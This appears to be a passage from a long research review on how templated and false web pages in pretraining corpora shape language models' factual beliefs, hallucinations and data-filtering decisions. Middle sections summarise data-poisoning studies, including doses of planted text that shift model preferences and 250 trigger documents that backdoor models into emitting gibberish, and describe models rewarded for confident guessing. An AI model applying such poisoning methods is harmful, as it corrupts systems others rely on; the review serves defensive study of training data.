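The largest model moderately preferred correct answers to random errors, but had no preference between correct answers and false ones that followed a coherent rule. In the second comparison, it preferred the correct answer 48.8% of the time. This is below 50% mainly because the false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. Among answers of equal length, the share was 49.3%.

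The smallest models had learned so little mathematics that they also gave probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no false answers in the training data, a model with 3.5 million parameters still gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability. On a second corpus made with different software, models with 12 million parameters already preferred correct answers to random errors (57.6%).

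The kind of error also affected what the models wrote. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the coherent rule.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

Researchers often measure such preferences by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong answers. The correct answer wins every comparison, 50% to 5%, even though the model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer.

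In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer in 87.4% of such pairs. That is 37.4 points above chance, about four times the 9.0-point margin in the full measure.

In another experiment, which isolates the effect, Krestnikov trained models on errors from several false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the result of the paired comparison from 47.0% to 79.1% but left the correct answer's share of probability almost unchanged (47.9% and 47.8%). An earlier version of the paper cited the increase in the paired comparison as central evidence that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but the 2026 version withdraws that argument.

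The paired comparison is still informative about a model's output. Software often picks the model's most probable answer, which may well be the correct one if the false answers are scattered. Scattered errors can therefore lead to fewer wrong outputs than a single repeated error, even when the model gives both kinds the same total probability.

### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors differ from coherent errors because the model can't predict them and because there are more of them for each problem. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov scored models against the same list of about 17.5 possible wrong answers per problem and varied the method for choosing which one to include in the corpus.

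| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a calculation that the models failed to learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three digits in the problem | 48.8% | Not tested |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | Not tested |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

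The correct answer did worst when the model could easily predict the error from the problem. This experiment gives better evidence than the first that predictability matters, because the list of possible errors stayed the same. It also extends the result to much larger models, though they are still small by current standards.

The correct answer's share can fall below 50% even if the model has not adopted the false rule. Between the correct answer and the wrong one that the corpus would have used, the smaller model still gave the correct answer 65.1% of their combined probability. The share was low because the rest of the probability was spread over other wrong answers, so the training may only have made the model less sure of the right one. The correct answer also kept a majority, 55.6% at 86 million parameters, against one coherent rule that altered only the first multiplication in each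 solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Frequency mattered both for errors that followed a coherent false rule and for random ones. When solutions from a false rule outnumbered correct ones three to two, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at four to one it did so in 90%. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model assigned the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

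### What this suggests about templates

These experiments did not use templated pages, so applying their results to templates is an inference. A script that picks every fortune at random makes errors like the random ones in the experiments. Praise for every hospital in a publisher's list is closer to a coherent error, because a model can predict it even for a hospital it has never encountered.

A slot can also contain a predictable error. If a script calculates people's net worth from their follower counts, a model might learn the formula, as it did with the single digit. It might also learn to give 1 January 1970 as the birthday of anyone obscure.

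The comparison is limited because the preference for correct answers to mathematics problems probably depends on those answers following rules that a model can learn. No rule connects Marlowe's name to her net worth, so the true figure can gain an advantage only by appearing more often than any false one.

Suppose ten pages give the true figure of $1 million and ten others each give a different invented amount. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the true figure a 50% probability and each false one 5%. If the ten false pages instead all say $4 million because they use the same purchased list, the two figures are equally likely, and one more page with the $4 million figure makes it the most likely answer.

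Krestnikov also tested ordinary text, replacing names consistently in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan". The models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs. On new paragraphs, they preferred the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. So in ordinary text too, the models showed no general preference for the truth when the false version was consistent.

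### Pages that crowd out other facts

Templated pages can also make it harder for a model to learn facts that the pages don't contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies, made by filling sentence templates with random birthdays, cities, universities and employers.

They measured knowledge in bits. A birthday chosen from 67,200 possible dates takes $\log_2 67{,}200$, or about 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48 bits, not counting the name. A model trained on each fact 100 times could store about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store roughly two million biographies.

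The researchers then added junk, so that only one eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared in training once or not at all. The researchers trained the model for eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the model's capacity for useful facts fell to as little as one twentieth, from about two million biographies to 100,000 in the example.

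The table compares each result with training on 100 encounters and no junk.

| Junk in the training data | Encounters with each useful fact | Source label on useful text | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | No | About 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | No | About 33% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | No | About 77% |
| 100 million people | 100 | Yes | About 50% |
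| 100 million people | 300 | Yes | About 100% |
| 1,000 people, repeated many times | 100 | No | About 100% |

The source label was a special token at the start of every useful biography. No one told the model what the label meant, but it evidently learned that facts after the label were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a domain name such as wikipedia.org to work the same way. A real domain name would be a less reliable label, because a site can contain both useful and useless text.

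The last row shows that junk took up capacity only when it was varied. A template that produces one page for each of millions of people therefore takes up more capacity than one page copied millions of times, although the model learns the copied page's claim better.

This harm doesn't depend on whether the pages are false. The junk contradicted nothing in the useful biographies, and accurate serial numbers for 100 million products would presumably have had a similar effect. The share of junk was also very high, and the loss would probably be much smaller in a filtered corpus where 5% of pages are templated.

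### How much false text it takes

The most direct evidence on how much false text it takes to affect a model comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in a model's training data. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted dialogues. Some of the dialogues made false comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and others favoured one company's products over another's. The researchers then fine-tuned the models into chatbots, which still leaned towards the planted answers when asked new questions about the same comparisons.

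That dose is larger than it sounds, because it amounts to 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million each. At 80 tokens per page, it would take 12,500 pages like Marlowe's to match that amount for a single claim. The paper also reports an effect from only 0.001% of tokens, but for an attack that makes a model produce gibberish, not for false claims.

In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported on models trained on medical falsehoods. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system whose researchers ran the study, they planted machine-generated misinformation in the Pile, an open training corpus, and standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the affected models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study as finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot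 reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, and that models also became more harmful on medical subjects the false articles did not cover. The 4.8% figure is more useful because it measures an increase, whereas the 7% may include errors that a model trained on clean data would also make.

After their study of reader comments, Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring Citroen than to the same statement with the names swapped. These claims are mostly opinions, so the experiment shows how planted text changes a preference, but not whether a false fact can replace a true one.

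| Study | Model | Dose, as share of tokens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | Preference for planted answers after fine-tuning | Consistent increase |
| Alber and colleagues | Trained on 100 billion tokens | 0.001% | Harmful medical content | 4.8% increase |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million parameters | 0.001% | Preference for the planted company | +3.0 points, +1.8 after instruction tuning |
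| Graf and colleagues | 65 million parameters | 0.1% | The same | +18.6 points, +7.4 after instruction tuning |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | The same | +11.2 points, +2.3 after instruction tuning |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | The same | +19.0 points, +2.6 after instruction tuning |

All of these tests measured what models say or find probable, not how a false claim affects their later decisions.

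### How much remains after instruction tuning

At the 0.1% dose, about 40% of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' smallest model remained after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. Only 14% remained in the largest model. Those planted texts were dialogues with labels for the user and the assistant. The researchers also planted the same kind of text without labels, which looks more like an ordinary web page. This raised the largest model's preference by 18.2 points during pretraining, but after tuning it was 0.3 points below a clean model's.

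False pages may still do harm after tuning. The text without labels was tested in its own format before tuning and in a chat format afterwards, so the model may still have the preference but not show it in a chat. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance. In the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the effect persisted through two kinds of fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though their planted text was all dialogue, which may have helped the effect carry over to a chatbot.

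### Share of tokens or number of pages?

At the 0.001% dose, Graf and colleagues' largest model shifted almost four times as much as their smallest. This might seem to mean that larger models are more easily influenced. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as much planted text for the largest model. Multiplying the doses out gives this comparison, using the shift before instruction tuning:

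| Planted tokens | Parameters | Share of tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 points |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 points |
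| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 points |

The amount of planted text predicts the shift much better than its share of the training data does. About 270,000 planted tokens shifted a small model and one eleven times larger by similar amounts, although their share of the larger model's data was ten times lower. Above a few million tokens, the shift levelled off at around 20 points.

If this holds for larger models, a corpus builder can't rely on diluting false pages with good text. Adding a trillion tokens of good text on other subjects would lower the share of false pages about Marlowe, but might do little to change what a model learns from them. TechSpot quotes Alber and colleagues' estimate that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That estimate keeps the share at 0.001%, so it could be too high if the effect depends on the number of articles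 rather than their share. An auditor should report both the number of pages that make a claim and their share of the corpus.

### Why 250 documents don't change a belief

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, also found that the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data. In its experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

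However, these documents taught a response to a trigger phrase rather than a false claim. In an example from Anthropic, an ordinary sentence about how plant cells absorb phosphate is followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A model trained on such documents produces gibberish whenever it encounters the trigger. Hardly any other text in the corpus contains that phrase, so nothing competes with the planted response, whereas a false claim about vaccines has to compete with a great many pages that contradict it.

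An obscure person's name is a little like a trigger, because few other pages mention it. If 250 pages all said that Edda Marlowe had $4 million, a model might well learn the figure. But 250 pages from one template usually describe 250 different people, so each false fortune appears only once, and the model will probably forget most of them. However, the pages all repeat the template's fixed text and state a figure for the person they describe.

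## What they teach a model about asserting without evidence

The placeholder birthday on Priya Calloway's page looks as definite as the true one on Tobias Renn's. A model that trains on thousands of such pages probably won't retain most of the figures, but it may learn to follow a name and "has a net worth of" with an amount, even when it has no information about the person. It would then make unsupported assertions, which are definite statements with no adequate basis in what it learned or was given, even about people who appear on none of the pages.

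No published experiment appears to test this hypothesis directly. A direct test would train two models on corpora that are identical except that the templates in one indicate when information is missing. The evidence comes from studies of other questions, and some of it suggests that models would make unsupported assertions even without templated pages in their training data.

### Learning the slot before the person

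The closest thing to a test is *How do language models learn facts?* by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025). They trained small models, with 44 million parameters by default, on script-generated biographies of invented people. The script filled sentence templates with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer.

The models first learned how common each value was, and gave each employer a probability that matched its overall frequency, regardless of whom the biography was about. Their performance then plateaued, for longer when the data covered more people, before they began to connect values with names.

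Before that last phase, a model is about as uncertain as it should be. Suppose a net worth slot has 20 equally common amounts. A model with no information about a person minimizes its average loss by giving each amount 5%, which yields a loss of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. But as soon as the models in the study began to learn about the people in their data, they began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it. In the example, putting 90% of the probability on one baseless amount would raise the average loss to about 5.0. The models were less confident about new people than about those in their data, so their confidence still carried some information.

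Every biography in this study was correct, so the overconfidence didn't come from false pages. The biographies were also complete, and the results can't show whether that contributed, because Zucchet and colleagues did not train a model on biographies that sometimes give a birthplace as unknown.

A slot's most common value can also displace a rarer true one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that describes Brand A's shoes as red a thousand times as often as it describes Brand B's as blue. A model may then learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand. When the researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on questions about subjects that were often obscure, it answered 13% correctly, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 32%. They blame unequal frequencies rather than polluted data, but this is an interpretation, because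 they didn't vary either one in a corpus.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar gap in commercial models. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked the models which scientist was being described. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and in many of these cases the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. A confident wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. Hu and colleagues also attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training data, but they could not inspect that data.

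### Errors that need no false pages

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some false statements are a statistical consequence of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 by comparing the tasks of producing and recognising valid statements.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model gives to statement $x$. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. The test for this classifier consists half of statements from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half of errors picked uniformly at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of this test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the model's own output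 is at least

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The bound follows in three steps:

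1. Suppose that the classifier wrongly accepts a share $a$ of all errors. Each of them has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at least $a$ of the model's output.
2. Suppose that it wrongly rejects a share $b$ of real text. Then at least $b - \delta$ of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, and the rest are errors.
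3. Adding the two gives at least $a + b - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| - \delta$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is $(a+b)/2$.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. This makes $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

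To apply this to a whole corpus, one needs to know how often the model will face such a person. A classic estimate, due to Alan Turing, is the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only ones about their person, then about a fifth of further birthday statements would be about someone new. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

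$$\text{err} + \delta \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The singleton rate $s$ is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training statements $N$. $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. There is a calibrated algorithm whose error rate hardly exceeds $s$, so a much stronger bound is impossible.

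### What one-off birthdays do to the bound

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 birthday statements, and 20,000 of them are the only one about their person, so the singleton rate is 20%. A publisher then adds 50,000 templated pages, each giving the birthday of a person who appears nowhere else. The rate rises to 70,000 ÷ 150,000, or about 47%.

This is only an illustration, because the theorem assumes that all the training data are valid. If the new birthdays are false, the proof no longer applies, although Kalai and colleagues expect faulty data to cause even more errors. With 100,000 statements, the correction term that contains $N$ is 33 percentage points, which is more than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With a thousand times as many statements of each kind, the lower bounds for a perfectly calibrated model would be about 18% before the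 new pages were added and 45% after.

The increase would be the same if all 50,000 birthdays were true. The bound applies to questions in the same proportions as in the training data, and the new pages add many questions about obscure people. The model might therefore get no worse at recalling the birthdays of people in the original corpus.

The theorem does give the hypothesis some support, because it allows for statements that an answer is unknown. If the 50,000 new pages had listed the birthday as unknown, they would have added to the total but not to the one-off birthdays, and the singleton rate would have fallen to 20,000 ÷ 150,000, or 13%. So the theory implies that it matters whether a template fills every slot, at least for questions of the same kind. It gives no reason to expect false birthdays to make a model more assertive about other subjects, such as chemistry.

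*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound in the earlier 2023 theorem becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models make more errors when more of the facts in their training data appear only once. They used 10,000 true statements about films to train simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements could stay so far below 100% because the models also became less calibrated.

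Miao and Kearns found an effect in the same direction when they fine-tuned four language models on biographies made from templates. Repeating some of the facts also helped in some cases. For one small model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. For two GPT-2 models, late repetition made the results worse, but early repetition reduced false statements by 8% to 10%. They conclude that removing duplicates isn't always beneficial. If ten accurate pages give a person's birthday and deduplication software keeps only one, a fact that was repeated ten times now appears once in the training data.

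### Telling reliable text from unreliable

A model might avoid learning bad habits from templated pages if it could recognise them as a separate, unreliable kind of text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models do something like this by grouping truthful sources, which share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, into a "persona". A model can then infer from a question whether a truthful or an untruthful persona should answer.

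As evidence, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on either true or false answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. The remaining questions covered unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned their answers from the others.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers to new TruthfulQA questions | Truthful answers on a separate test of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
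| True answers | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary search questions | 37.8% | 49.2% |

Training on false answers made the model less truthful about other subjects on both tests. The improvement from true answers is less convincing, because on the separate test it was well within the margin of error of about 10 points either way. Many TruthfulQA questions also contain a false assumption, so a model can raise its score by learning to answer "no".

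Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for its source, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. When some sources were consistently truthful and others consistently untruthful, the models extended a source's behaviour to an operator they had never seen it use. When each of the sources seen using every operator was right about only some operators, the models failed to do this. They even expected the most truthful of the other sources to be wrong about the new operator, because it most resembled a source that was wrong about that operator.

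A site that takes birthdays from a reliable database and invents the fortunes is more like these mixed sources. Its pages also imitate an encyclopedia, so a model that groups text by style could group them with the reliable sources. This reasoning about templates is speculative. Joshi and colleagues studied falsehoods that the training data support and explicitly excluded those a model makes up, which include most unsupported assertions.

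Confident wording might be one feature a model picks up. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia questions. GPT-3 answered 47% correctly on average after doubtful expressions and 40% after confident ones. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

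Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the question-and-answer forums in the Pile. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Expressions of doubt such as "It could be" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. The models may therefore have associated confident phrases with people who didn't know the answer, but the researchers did not test this by changing the training data.

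Their findings probably don't apply to most templated pages, which state a fortune without expressing certainty or doubt. In the same trivia test, GPT-3 got 63% right with no added phrase, more than with either of the two phrases above.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The best evidence that the form of an answer matters comes from fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 many factual questions, several times each, with different example questions in the prompt. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

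The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped early, before it had learned most of them, they did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy on the test questions roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of each kind that the model had learned. The loss included facts that the model had known well. After full training on unknown facts only, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% when training stopped early.

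The effect also appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model less accurate about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge.

Overwriting could explain part of the loss without any general habit of guessing. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, the models quickly lost much of what they knew about the old ones, before learning much about the new ones. Similarly, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

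But Gekhman and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the form of the answers. In a mixture of half known and half unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". This table converts their results into shares of all the test questions:

| Answers to unknown training questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
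| Definite | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Definite | Full | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Full | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but some correct answers were lost too. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. If pretraining worked the same way, a template that always gives an amount would teach a model to give one even for people it doesn't know about.

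This may not work the same way in pretraining, because every fact is unfamiliar at the start and the model can't yet distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. The facts in this study were also true. The researchers considered using invented ones but worried that these might give different results.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also argue that finished chatbots make unsupported assertions because developers reward them for it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing Edda Marlowe's birthday would therefore earn about 0.003 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If developers choose models and training methods by such scores, they favour models that guess. Only one of the ten popular tests the researchers examined could give any credit for "I don't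 know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $c > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a guess at Marlowe's birthday would lose almost 9 points on average.

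Some evidence supports Kalai and colleagues' view that later training matters. In tests that OpenAI published, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Rewards for guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained made confident errors about people who weren't in their training data, without any later training. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that such errors originate in pretraining, and use the rewards to explain why they persist.

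Answers from finished chatbots are poor evidence for either explanation. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates. One was 1 January, a common placeholder on templated pages, but a single answer isn't enough to tell where the date came from.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

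A researcher could write the same set of templated pages in two versions, one that always gives an amount and one that gives the net worth as unknown, and train a base model on each. A base model is one that has had no later training. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | Templates teach a general habit | One-off facts cause the errors | Later training causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
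| The two base models, on new people's net worth | More assertions after definite pages | More assertions after definite pages | No difference |
| The two base models, on unrelated subjects | More assertions after definite pages | No difference | No difference |
| One base model, after later training with and without a penalty for wrong answers | Little difference | The bound doesn't apply | Far fewer assertions with the penalty |

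The comparison on unrelated subjects would be the most informative, because only a general habit would carry over to them. If more than one explanation is right, the sizes of the differences would show how much each contributes. A third version of the pages, with true amounts, would show whether the falsehoods matter, since neither the habit nor the singleton bound depends on the claims being false.

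Comparing the models at a single point in training could be misleading. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many versions of Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. In one test, they showed the model obviously true and obviously false claims with the correct labels, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

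The model repeatedly switched between following what is true and what sounds true, even late in training and on randomly shuffled data. A related test checked whether the 32-billion-parameter model would do a sum or continue a pattern in the previous answers. Its accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens. With swings that large, two models trained on identical pages could look very different at one checkpoint, so a researcher would need to compare them at many checkpoints.

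## Deciding whether to remove, label or rewrite doubtful pages

A corpus builder who finds a family of doubtful pages can delete them, label them with their source, show them to the model less often than trusted pages, or have a language model rewrite them. Most research on these options measures how well a model predicts text or answers standard test questions, so applying it to false claims takes some inference.

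### Removal at ordinary budgets

Removing bad text usually improves a model trained with a fixed amount of computing. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with a quality classifier. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on question answering. Removing the worst-scoring 9% of the text improved the average result by 2.5%. Removing 54% improved it by only 0.7% and lowered results on questions about books by 6.7%. Newer filters have produced larger gains, such as the higher MMLU scores that Su and colleagues reported.

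Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured how much harm corrupted text does. They trained small models on up to 10 billion tokens of C4, after replacing half of the tokens in some documents with random ones. The part of the loss that depends on the data roughly followed

$$\frac{B}{D^{0.396}\,Q^{0.401}},$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens, $Q$ is the share of documents left clean (from 50% to 100%), and $B$ is a constant. Because the exponents are almost equal, the loss depends on $D \times Q$, which is the amount of clean text. A corrupted document was therefore worth about as much as no document at all. Deleting it would save the computing spent on it but would hardly change the loss. This says little about false pages, because random tokens don't make claims.

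### When the unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that removal can even make a model worse if the developer has enough computing power. They took random samples of Common Crawl, with 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the full text with five filtered versions:

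| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limit on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the rules behind RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million or more parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, once they had trained for long enough.

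The unfiltered sample did better partly because the filtered versions ran out of new text. A training run of 10 billion tokens goes through the full sample about 15 times, but it goes through DCLM's 14 million tokens about 700 times. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM's text, and the unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

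They then added junk on purpose, in one test using extra web pages with the words of each page shuffled. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with this text than without it, even with several times as much shuffled text as normal text. They suggest that shuffled pages still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Few developers today could train long enough for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. The larger the sample, the more passes this took. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens but ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The estimate is uncertain because that pool is 24,000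 times larger than any they tested.

Their main measure was also loss on C4, educational web pages and synthetic text, and a lower loss doesn't mean that a model is more accurate.

### The exception for false text

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks like good text. They expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such text is fairly rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for pages related to questions from MMLU and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23.

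This is reassuring about textbook facts, but not about the obscure facts on many templated pages. The text also dates from before 2023, when much less AI-written text was online, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more AI-written text would be harmful.

An appendix to the paper gives a simple model of when a filter improves a fact. It assumes that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If the correct answer has share $P$, and a filter keeps a share $k_t$ of the text with the correct answer and $k_f$ of the text with wrong answers, the new share is

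$$P' = \frac{P}{P + (1-P)\,k_f/k_t}.$$

A filter raises $P$, the share of pages with the correct answer, only if the fraction of false pages it keeps, $k_f$, is smaller than the fraction of true pages it keeps, $k_t$. Suppose nine in ten pages about Edda Marlowe give the figure as $4 million and one in ten gives the correct $1 million, so $P$ is 10%. The quality filter in the earlier example kept 42.5% of false pages and 41.5% of true ones, which would lower $P$ to 9.8%. A filter based on fact-checking that kept 10% of the false pages and 90% of the true ones would raise $P$ to 50%. For the astronomy questions, $P$ is already about 94%, so even a perfect filter could add only about six percentage points.

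A stricter quality filter is a poor response to templated pages with false claims. It removes more pages of every kind, including accurate ones, and may not change the ratio of true to false.

### Labelling pages with their source

A developer who can't tell which pages are false can still label each page with its source for the model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that labelling useful biographies restored much of the knowledge that junk data had displaced, but they used synthetic data.

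Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried labels on real web pages. They put a line with the domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", before each document. The model could read this line, but the loss covered only the document. For the last 10% of training, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them.

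A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of pages labelled with their web addresses, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. The same size of model trained on as many tokens without labels averaged 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled model. Adding the labels takes almost no extra work, because most corpora already record each page's address.

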